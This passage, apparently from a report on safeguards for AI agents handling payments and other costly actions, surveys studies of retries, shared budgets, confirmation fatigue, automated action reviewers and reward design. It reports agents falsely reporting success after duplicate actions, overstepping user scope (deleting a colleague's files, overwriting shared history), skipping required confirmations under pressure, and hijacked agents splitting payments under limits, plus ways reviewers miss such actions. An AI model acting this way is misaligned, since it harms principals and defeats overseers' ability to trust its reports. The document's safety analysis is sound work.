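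Retries can cause repetition that is harder to notice. Suppose an agent sends an $800 payment, the connection times out, and the agent sends the payment again. Both payments have the correct recipient and amount, so a gate that checks each call separately has no basis for blocking the second.

Checking before a retry helps but doesn't always prevent a duplicate. In a test in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a product announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the account's recent posts before publishing again, but the original request was still on its way and went through 90 seconds into the run. The announcement appeared twice, and the agent reported the task as completed. GPT-6 Astra published the announcement only once under the same fault. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, sent an email twice after a server error and also reported success.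 Each result comes from a single run, so these results don't establish how often duplicates happen.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent sends with a request and repeats with every retry. If the receiving system supports these keys, it acts at most once on each key. Claude Opus 5.5 included a key unprompted in another run of the same test, so its retry after a timeout was harmless.

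The label has to identify the job, not the attempt. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time interval. A retry that falls into the next interval therefore gets a new label and could pay an invoice twice. Two agents handling the same invoice could also pay it twice. Two genuine $20 payments to one person within the interval could merge into one. For invoices, a label made from the supplier's name and the invoice number avoids all three problems. Claude's label also identified the job, by combining the software's version number with the name of the site.

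If the receiving system doesn't support keys, the paper's software retries only after confirming that the action has not succeeded. The paper acknowledges that this leaves a small window in which duplicates can occur, and the LinkedIn post fell in that window. If a payment can't be reversed, the agent should wait until it knows what happened to the first attempt, or ask.

Keys don't prevent the 400 refunds. Each refund is a separate job with its own key, so a system that uses the keys correctly will still pay all 400, once each.

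### Several agents spending one budget

When several agents work for one principal, each can stay within its own limit while the total far exceeds what the principal can afford. Mohammadi simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders up to $50,000. The company was willing to risk $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. Normally the agents bought at different times, but for a twentieth of the simulated period, news of a price rise made each of them 100 times as likely to place an order.

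With only the individual limits in place, the company exceeded its $250,000 limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. Mohammadi compared this with a shared ledger that checked every order before it ran. A typical order loses about 25% of its value after cancellations and resale, but the ledger charged 52% to allow for bad outcomes. It blocked any order that would have taken the total above $250,000. The company then stayed within its limit in every run, and its average loss was about half the limit because the charges were set so high.

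In Mohammadi's study, the individual limits let losses reach 2.4 times the company's tolerance with 50 agents and 48 times with 1,000. The second figure is less informative than it looks, because Mohammadi kept the tolerance at $250,000 while the number of agents grew twentyfold. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents could probably bear a larger loss.

Dividing the money equally in advance would avoid the need for a ledger, but each agent would get only $5,000. At 52%, a typical $15,000 order uses $7,800, so most orders would be impossible even when no other agent was buying.

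A shared budget can block legitimate work. The ledger approved every routine order before the rush but only 14% of those during it, and afterwards it blocked ordinary purchases until the budget renewed. One rogue group of agents could also use up everyone's allowance. In that test, an innocent group completed 48% of its work when all groups shared only one ledger, and 89% when each group also had its own limit.

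The ledger fails if its charges are wrong, and a shared cause can make them all wrong at once. In one variant, the price rise also cut the recoverable share of an order's value from 75% to 25%, as might happen if everyone tried to cancel at the same time. Losses then exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, although the ledger still showed the company within the limit. Agents that work from the same information can also all go wrong at once. In *HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on a seven-agent finance system, corrupting the shared information succeeded more often than the three other kinds of attack.

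### Splitting to stay under a limit

An attacker who knows about a $50 approval limit can have a hijacked agent send a large sum in $49 payments. Financial regulators faced this problem long before AI agents existed. A bank in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and it must add together a customer's smaller transactions on the same business day if it knows about them. Federal law also makes it a crime to split deposits to avoid the report, even if the customer earned the money legally.

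The duty to add up is a better model for a gate than the criminal ban, which depends on the customer's purpose. A gate can't observe purpose, and an agent that issues 400 refunds may not be trying to avoid anything. A rule about totals works the same way whether the refunds come from an attack, a misunderstanding or a loop. For example, a gate could require approval whenever the next refund would bring the total since the last approval above $1,000. The shop's owner would get 19 approval requests during the 400 refunds, and no more than $980 could go out between requests.

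In Mohammadi's simulation, an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into small payments, and individual limits let all of it through. The shared ledger let through $459,000, however small the payments were, because it charged by the total amount rather than the number of payments. Also capping each agent's share of the budget reduced this to $200,000.

Someone has to decide which actions to count in one total. Counting by recipient misses an agent that pays 400 different people, so the safest total covers everything one principal would have to bear. The period matters too. When Mohammadi's attacker spread payments over three budget periods, 72% of the attack got through because the budget renewed each period. A single larger budget covering all three periods either stopped all activity or made no difference. A monthly cap on top of the daily one is therefore worth having, but it is hard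 to set one that blocks a slow theft and still leaves room for a busy month.

Totals matter for information too. An agent that may look up one customer at a time can copy the whole customer list with enough lookups. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes recording which tables, fields and accounts an agent has touched over a session. A gate could then require approval after the fiftieth different customer, even though each lookup was within the agent's permissions.

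### What happened when CASEL kept a running budget

A running total can stop an agent, but it could also determine how closely to check each action, so that an agent that has already taken many risks faces more scrutiny. *CASEL* tested this in its simulation of 20-action tasks. The controller estimated the expected loss of each action it let run without a safeguard and added it to a ledger. If the next action would have pushed the ledger over its budget, the controller had to apply a safeguard, however small that action's risk was.

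| At equal computing cost | CASEL | CASEL with a running budget |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks | 7.02% | 11.82% |
| Average total harm | 0.123 | 0.167 |
| Actions with no safeguard | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| Actions sent to a person | 8.7% | 4.3% |

The controller checked more actions with the budget than without it, but more harm still occurred. Late in a task, when the ledger was full, it sent low-risk actions to review. Both versions used the same total compute, so these checks left less for the risky actions, and only half as many of those went to a person.

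Checking a low-risk action because the agent took risks earlier is a poor use of scrutiny, since those risks don't make the action any more worth checking. For the same reason, the bookkeeper with time for twenty checks a day should use them on the calls with the highest expected loss.

The budget halved the number of human approvals. The two versions did about equally well when compared at equal numbers of approvals instead of equal computing cost, so an operator with cheap computing and busy staff would lose little by using the budget. But it didn't guarantee that expected harm would stay within the set limit, which might have justified keeping a ledger. That guarantee holds only if no estimate is below the true risk, and the estimates were too low for 54% of the unchecked actions. The ledger also left out harm from actions that went wrong despite a safeguard, which made up about half of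 the total harm.

A hard cap on total loss has a different purpose from CASEL's budget, so none of this counts against using one. CASEL's budget only moved checks from one action to another, without ever stopping a task, and the test measured whether that lowered the average harm. A cap of $1,000 on a day's refunds blocks the 21st refund of $49, so the shop can't lose more than $980 that day even if every estimate is wrong. An operator can use both methods by capping the total and, within that cap, assigning checks to the actions with the highest expected loss.

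Past risks should affect the next check in two situations. One is when the principal is running out of money, because by Bernoulli's formula each further loss then hurts more. The other is when earlier actions are evidence about later ones. In CASEL's simulation, errors in a task were linked only because some tasks were harder than others. If the agent is following an attacker's instruction, a series of risky steps suggests that the next one is dangerous too. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes a defence against such attacks in which risky steps use up a shared budget. The amount each step uses depends on its worst likely outcomes instead of its average outcome.

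### Approving and testing a batch

For a planned batch, the simplest remedy is to ask the owner to approve the whole batch at once. The request should give the number of refunds, the total and the rule the agent used to choose the customers, since a misunderstanding that affects the whole batch is usually in the rule. If the request is "Refund 400 customers, $19,600 in all, because they appear on the recall list", the owner can reply that the list was only a draft. The gate should then accept only those 400 refunds, or the agent could add to the batch after the owner approved it. A single approval does little about scattered errors, because nobody will find eight wrong refunds by reading a summary.

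A small trial batch can expose a mistake that the owner would miss in a summary. The agent issues ten refunds and holds the other 390 until someone has checked the first ten against the orders. If the agent misunderstood which refunds to issue and the check reveals it, the shop loses $490 instead of $19,600, and the expected loss falls from $392 to $9.80.

Some misunderstandings affect only part of a batch. If a share s of the refunds is wrong, a random trial of k refunds includes at least one wrong refund with probability of about 1 − (1 − s)^k. Suppose the agent has mishandled every customer who paid partly with a voucher, and these customers make up 20% of the batch. A trial of ten refunds would include at least one of them 89% of the time, and a trial of 20 would 99% of the time. The agent has to pick the customers at random, because the ten oldest orders might all date from before the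 shop introduced vouchers. If the errors are scattered and affect only 2% of refunds, a trial of ten includes at least one only 18% of the time.

A trial works only if the rest of the batch waits for the check. Mohammadi's simulation included a circuit breaker that halted all purchases once observed losses reached the company's limit. Losses ended 3% above the limit when the breaker received loss data immediately, but reached 2.2 times the limit when the data was delayed by as long as the rush of purchases lasted. An agent that sends ten refunds and keeps sending more while someone checks them has much the same problem.

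When actions come in a loop or an unplanned series, nobody has a batch to approve, but the software can still show the model a running total. After each refund, the tool could return a line such as "212 refunds today, $10,388 in all". The total should come with every result, because in Anthropic's replays of its cybersecurity incidents, a reminder lost much of its effect within three turns. Marks and Vollberg found that models respond more strongly to size when they can compare sums, which gives some reason to expect a total to help, but they measured ratings of money, not decisions to stop. A tester could check this by holding the next refund at $49, varying only the total shown beside it, and recording how often the agent stops to ask. Until someone has done that, the gate should also use the total, because the gate works whether or not the model responds to the figure.

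## What confirmation requests achieve and how they wear out

The earlier examples set thresholds for when an agent should ask a person, on the assumption that the person catches every error or, at worst, misses a third. In the largest experiment so far, real reviewers missed far more than a third, so an agent should ask only when no less disruptive response will do.

### Between acting and refusing

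An agent has several choices besides going ahead and refusing. For a bakery's agent, they might look like this, from the lowest stakes to the highest:

| Response | Stakes it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Act and report | Trivial loss, easy to undo | Move an old price list to the trash and mention it in the evening summary |
| Act after a delay | Small loss, hard to undo afterwards | Hold an email to a supplier for ten minutes so that the owner can stop it |
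| Preview | Moderate loss, from a mistake the owner would spot at a glance | Show the owner the new online menu before publishing it |
| Verify first | Moderate loss that depends on a fact in the records | Match a $600 invoice to the delivery note before paying |
| Ask | Large loss that depends on what the owner wants | Request approval for an $8,400 flour bill |
| Require two people | Loss that could close the business | Have both owners approve a new bank account for all card payments |
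| Decline | Harm that the owner has no right to approve | Refuse to delete tax records that the law requires the bakery to keep |

If nobody responds, a delayed action goes ahead and the email is sent, whereas a question leaves the action undone and the flour bill unpaid. A delay therefore suits only actions in which the owner could tolerate a mistake even without having reviewed them. Checking records takes none of the owner's time, so the agent should try it before asking whenever a record could settle the matter.

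### How needless requests weaken later ones

Doctors have long faced a similar problem because their software interrupts them with warnings and reminders. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and six newly introduced reminders did not become less effective over time. The number of reminders per visit and their repetition seem to have lowered acceptance, though the study compared clinicians with one another and did not vary the reminders experimentally.

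A tired doctor dismisses a warning, while a tired user approves a request, but in both cases the person has stopped reading. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for agents by assuming that a reviewer is perfectly reliable up to some number of requests and then declines:

chance of catching an error = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. When C is 25, the chance falls by two percentage points with each request after the 25th, until it reaches 20% at the 65th.

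Suppose an agent asks its principal to confirm 100 actions a day, roughly the number of requests 63 tasks would produce at the rate in Waghmare and Sufi's replay. Ten of the actions, scattered randomly through the day, are wrong. The operator then lets the 50 least risky actions run without confirmation, and two of the ten errors are among them.

| Requests per day | Errors among them | Average chance of catching each | Errors caught |
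|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 |
| The riskiest 50 | 8 | 87% | 7.0 |
| The riskiest 25 | 6 | 100% | 6.0 |
| 50 chosen at random | 5 | 87% | 4.4 |

The reviewer catches more errors when the operator halves the requests, even though two errors never reach her. But this works only if the operator can tell which requests matter. If the operator drops half of them at random, five errors never reach the reviewer, and her better attention to the remaining requests doesn't make up for that.

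A needless request therefore costs more than the $1 of attention in the earlier examples. Suppose the reviewer has passed her 25th request, and the errors in the day's remaining requests have an expected total loss of $100 if she caught none of them. One more request lowers her chance of catching each error by two percentage points, which raises the cost of that request from $1 to $3. With a 2% error rate, the smallest loss that justifies a request rises from $50 to $150.

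The model's shape is an assumption. Turan's simulation used 125 coding actions, the same capacity and no human reviewers. The best policy sent 64% of actions to the simulated reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw every action.

### What Claude Code's users approve

For a long time, Claude Code asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were fine. Stronger evidence of carelessness is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work, although a plan also gives people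 more to disagree with.

The company tested attention directly with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

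That decline fits the fatigue model, but Turan's reviewer begins the day catching everything, while these testers let five out of six dangerous commands through when they were fresh. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of errors in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. In the earlier example with ten errors, she catches 1.1 if she sees all 100 requests and 1.4 if she sees only the riskiest 50. Asking less often still helps, but nearly nine errors get through either way. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and people may take more care with their own files. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these prompts.

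In a February 2026 study of autonomy, Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents. It estimated that 0.8% were irreversible and that a person appeared to be involved in 73%. Claude made both judgements from limited context, and "involved" could mean much less than approving the call. Human involvement was less common on harder tasks, falling from 87% of calls on the simplest to 67% on the most complex.

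Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is a sensible way to supervise code edits, which the user can reverse, but it offers little protection against an irreversible payment, because the user interrupts after the money has gone. Operators also can't count on the agent to take more care when nobody is watching, since removing oversight made many safe agents unsafe in AURA-Eval.

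Claude Code also stopped on its own, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Only 11% of these stops were to get approval for an action. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

### Handing routine approvals to a second model

Anthropic introduced auto mode to address habitual approval. In this mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Reading files and editing those inside the project need no review. For everything else, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A quick first check blocks actions when in doubt, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first has blocked.

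Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff and on 52 real cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check removed nearly all the needless blocks but let more of the overeager actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

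In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but treated a vague instruction as consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history, an action with much wider effects than the user had agreed to. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

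A mistaken block does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

Auto mode's later figures are better. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so adding a typical human reviewer would have helped very little. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) it is now the starting mode on every plan. Anthropic still advises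 people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

OpenAI built a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask in three, so the user answered three questions instead of 720. The reviewer also refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour.

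An outside test gave much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on system-maintenance tasks with deliberately incomplete instructions. Their automatic reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised. A stronger reviewer model did not reliably help.

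The two sets of results are compatible because Anthropic's testers faced obviously dangerous commands, whereas 132 of the 143 actions in this study broke a rule that nobody had told the reviewer. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent chose some that belonged to a colleague. Yang and colleagues then added one statement of scope to each request, such as a limit to the user's own files, and resubmitted the same actions. The share wrongly approved fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the statement included, none of them proposed an action outside the limits in 384 runs.

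A sentence at the start of a task can therefore replace many questions during it. But the researchers wrote theirs using the answer key, and a real user may not think to mention the colleague's files.

Some of the remaining errors came from assuming that recoverable actions need less care. In one run with the scope stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium in risk, and approved 16 of them. For 15 of the 16, its reasons included reversibility, small scale or limited scope. A low expected loss is a good reason not to interrupt someone, but the agent still needs permission to delete a colleague's files.

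### How people review an agent's work

People outside the software industry did better than Anthropic's testers in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands, in which seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action, a second answered only the questions that an automatic reviewer passed on, and a third first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

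| Unrequested action | Approved when asked about everything | Approved after automatic review | Approved under own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |

The first group blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and the second 53.9%. The group that set its own rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer than the first. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the action came up, and then they usually approved it. They may have felt that setting rules had already made them safe, but Yan didn't test this.

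These results are evidence against a simple version of the fatigue argument. The group asked to approve every action was the strictest, even though it answered 18 questions and the other groups only about ten or eleven. Eighteen questions may be too few to tire anyone, however. Yan's participants may also have had a higher catch rate than those in Anthropic's experiment because they read plain descriptions instead of computer commands. In addition, more than a third of the requests were unwarranted, which gave them much more reason to stay alert than a reviewer who sees one bad request in a hundred.

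Feeling alert is a poor guide to how well someone is reviewing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes faulty. When a fault made the automatic checks fail, participants readily found it. When the checks passed, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. Many had inspected the work, but with general checks that could not have revealed the problem. An operator therefore can't infer careful review from the time someone spends inspecting the work.

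The timing of confirmation requests also matters. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated how to space confirmations through a long task to minimize the total time spent checking and redoing work. In a trial with 48 people, this cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred it. The calculation treats an error as work to redo, so a step that can't be undone needs a check before it, regardless of the schedule.

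### Whether agents ask at the right moments

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, many of them in pairs meant to differ in only one feature. A model could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Making the action irreversible reduced how often models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. More than half of the pairs testing these two features also differed in some other way, so the figures are rough.

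All ten models asked for permission less often when they had to do the task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but stopped to ask in only 4.2% of the tasks. The cause is unclear, because the tasks also did not show the proposed action or mention permission. But the gap resembles the one that Tang and colleagues found between recognising a risk and acting on it.

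When a written rule gave the answer, three of the models made the right choice at least 97% of the time. Agents follow rules less reliably when a customer pushes back. *Concordat* (2026) used a simulated airline whose policy requires an agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes. When simulated customers applied pressure, a standard agent running Claude Haiku 5.5 made 50 changes without that confirmation, in 29 of 128 runs. An agent under the paper's own control system made none, though it completed 105 tasks and the standard agent completed 112. Operators should therefore use software to enforce any confirmation that matters.

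### What a good request contains

Many confirmation requests give people little information for judging the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command instead of what the command would do to the files. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, actions were approved automatically, for example because the user had turned off all prompts. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) wanted to know whether an action matched their intention and whether they could undo it.

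A request should state the amount with its unit, the number of people or records affected, how long the action can be undone, and the alternative. A bakery's agent might write: "Refund 31 customers a total of 1,240 US dollars for Saturday's cancelled cakes? The refunds are final once sent. You could instead issue store credit, which you could cancel for 30 days. Reply 'refund', 'credit' or 'neither'."

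Offering an alternative in a confirmation request matters because the agent may already have made the important choice before it asks. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) were frustrated when an agent picked one of several reasonable options without consulting them, even though it asked before placing an order. But the agent also has to make clear what each answer means. When Pochampally replied to agents' questions with a plain yes, the agents went ahead after 97.5% of simple permission questions, but after only 65% of questions that offered an alternative.

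Software should fill in the facts in a confirmation request from the outside system wherever it can. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only the staging environment, so a request it wrote itself would probably have repeated the mistake. A request that named the live customer database would have given Crane a reason to refuse.

None of these studies varied the four items to see whether they help people catch errors. Yan's participants saw the amount or recipient when an action had one, and those who reviewed every action still approved 40% of the unrequested actions. An operator could test this by planting known, harmless errors among the requests, a method that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends for detecting when a reviewer's attention is fading. The operator should use whichever wording helps reviewers catch more of the planted errors. If reviewers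 catch few with any wording, the operator should stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

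## Rewards that make caution grow with the stakes

If reviewers miss most of the errors in the work they check, an agent should make fewer errors and save its questions for the payments that could do serious damage. Developers could train this behavior with reinforcement learning by subtracting more from the agent's reward when a mistake loses more money. Researchers have tested several parts of such a reward separately, but no published experiment appears to have trained an agent with a penalty that grows with the money lost.

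### Penalties for closing off options

Around 2018, researchers tried a related idea in gridworlds, which are simulated grids a few squares across where an agent moves one square at a time. Nobody can list every kind of damage an agent might do, so the researchers penalised the agent for making anything impossible that had been possible before.

The simplest penalty for irreversible actions applies when an agent can't get back to an earlier state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show that any permanent action then incurs the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred. Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach each possible state, on average, compared with doing nothing. More damage usually puts more states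 out of reach, so the penalty grows.

In one test, the agent had to push a box out of its way. A short route jammed the box in a corner for good, and a slightly longer one left it movable. The simple penalty treated both pushes as irreversible, so the agent jammed the box. With relative reachability, it took the longer route. But the measure gives every state the same weight, so a bakery's agent might be penalized no more for losing a customer list than for losing an old draft. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback. They also concede that the exact calculation isn't feasible in anything more complex than a gridworld.

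Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measured lost options by goals instead of states:

penalty = λ × (total change in the agent's ability to achieve other goals) / (its total ability if it does nothing)

The other goals can be random, and as few as five were enough in the gridworlds. The multiplier λ sets how strong the penalty is. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because finishing ended its ability to achieve anything else. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) develops the method by adjusting λ during use to keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes within a limit.

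Reversibility-aware learning estimates from experience whether a step is more likely than its reverse. Vases often break but never mend themselves, so breaking one looks irreversible. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes an agent that uses a reversibility classifier to decide when it needs help. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises earlier methods for applying the same threshold to every action. None of these measures includes a monetary amount.

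### Rewarding a model for declining to answer

The closest tested relative of a reward that scales with the stakes comes from question answering. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, call their method Reinforced Hesitation. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ, which in this method is the price of an error. If r is the model's reliability, the chance that its answer is right, then answering earns r − λ × (1 − r) on average. That is above zero only when

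r > λ / (1 + λ)

Telling a model about the penalty did little to make it more cautious. Mohamadi and colleagues stated penalties from 1 to 100 in prompts to 11 frontier models, all since superseded. On 1,273 medical questions, no model declined to answer, though each got between 6% and 36% wrong. Graduate-level science questions were a partial exception, as GPT-4o declined 5% of them with no stated penalty and 21% at a penalty of 100.

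Training worked much better. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, for each value of λ and tested it on hard mathematics problems.

| λ in training | Answer only if surer than | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

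A penalty of 1 removed nearly half the errors and lowered the share of correct answers by less than a percentage point. Raising it from 5 to 10 removed about half of the errors left at 5, but lowered the share of correct answers by 19 points. Training the decision directly also worked better than training a model to state its confidence and then applying the 91% threshold, which gave about as many wrong answers but only 42.7% correct.

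A payment agent is a harder case because its stakes change from one invoice to the next. When the researchers trained a single model on mixed penalties and stated the current penalty in each prompt, its rate of declining rose by only 8 percentage points across the range, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. A model trained on the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one told the true penalty. Moon similarly found that a model trained on stated thresholds did not consistently follow thresholds missing from its training.

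One explanation is that the mixed model had little to gain from adjusting to the penalty. Based on the scores that Mohamadi and colleagues report, using the best of the five trained models for each penalty would score only about 0.03 more per problem than using the best single model for all penalties. Rewards vary far more than that, so the incentive could be stronger.

An operator could also avoid the problem with a gate that checks the amount and sends large payments to a model trained with a high λ. Nobody appears to have tried this with payments.

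### From answers to payments

The same kind of reward can be written for an agent that pays invoices. A correct payment earns 1. If the agent asks first, the task still gets done, but the question costs c, so it earns 1 − c. A wrong payment forfeits the reward of 1 and also costs κ for every dollar lost. If m is the number of dollars lost, then

average reward for acting = r − (1 − r) × κm

Acting beats asking when this exceeds 1 − c, which rearranges to

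(1 − r) × (1 + κm) < c

This is the expected-loss rule again, with the loss measured in units of reward. A model that maximised this reward would follow the rule without having to calculate anything. With κ = 0.01 and c = 0.2, it should ask when the possible loss exceeds these amounts:

| Reliability | Ask when the loss would exceed |
|---|---|
| 80% | $0 |
| 90% | $100 |
| 95% | $300 |
| 98% | $900 |
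| 99% | $1,900 |

Caution also grows with the cost of undoing an action, because m includes only what the principal would lose. If the payer can recover 90% of the money after $5 of effort, an agent with 98% reliability should ask only about payments above $8,950.

The two constants also imply dollar values that a designer might not intend. At $100 per unit of reward, a finished task is worth $100 and a question costs $20. A designer who thinks a question costs $1 might lower c to 0.01. But an agent less than 99% reliable would then ask about every payment, because failing the task reduces the reward by at least 1, however small the payment.

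The formula assumes that the person always catches the error. If people caught only 13.6% of errors, the rate for Anthropic's paid testers, the $900 threshold would rise to about $7,250. Training with a simulated user who catches every error would therefore teach the agent to ask more often than is worthwhile with real reviewers.

We can also calculate the incentive to notice the amount. Suppose half of an agent's payments would lose $10 if wrong and half would lose $10,000, and its reliability is 98%. Following the rule earns about 0.89 per task, always asking earns 0.80, and never asking earns slightly less than zero. Noticing the amount therefore earns about 0.09 more per task than always asking, three times the gain available in the mathematics experiment. This gives some reason to hope that one model could learn the rule, but only an experiment could show that it does.

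### How training can lose the amount

Even a well-chosen reward can fail, because a popular training method discards much of the information about size. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times. As Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, the software then scores each attempt against the others:

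score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far apart the rewards are. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

Suppose an agent handles the same invoice eight times. It pays correctly four times, asks three times, and pays the wrong account once, with no way to get the money back.

| Attempt | Reward, $1,000 lost | Score | Reward, $1 million lost | Score |
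|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays correctly (four times) | 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Asks (three times) | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| Pays the wrong account (once) | −10 | −2.64 | −10,000 | −2.65 |

The second loss is a thousand times larger, but the score hardly changes. As the loss grows, so does the standard deviation, so the score of the one bad attempt approaches −√7, or about −2.65. If the other seven attempts all earned the same reward, the score would be −√7 for a loss of any size.

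Most groups contain no disaster. If an agent with 98% reliability pays eight times, all eight payments are correct 85% of the time. When four attempts pay correctly and four ask, the rewards are 1 and 0.8, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns this small difference into scores of +1 and −1. Training then pushes hard against asking, and it would push just as hard if the penalty for asking were 0.002 instead of 0.2.

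To see the combined result of both effects, suppose four attempts always pay and four always ask. Averaged over the possible errors, the scores favour paying once the agent is right about 75% of the time. This threshold is almost the same for $1,000 and $1 million. Under the reward itself, paying is the better choice only above 98.2% reliability for $1,000 and 99.998% for $1 million.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that in groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. An agent trained on pairs in which one attempt pays and the other asks would therefore learn to pay whenever it is right more often than wrong, however large the penalty for a wrong payment.

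These calculations treat the agent's choice in isolation, and nobody has checked them by training a payment agent. But researchers have documented related effects of the same division. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a group split seven to one gets inflated scores, so training concentrates on tasks that are nearly settled. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the division amplifies noise when rewards in a group hardly differ. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that the division makes models overconfident when they predict chance outcomes. Overconfidence would make a payment agent ask even less often.

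### Putting the amount back

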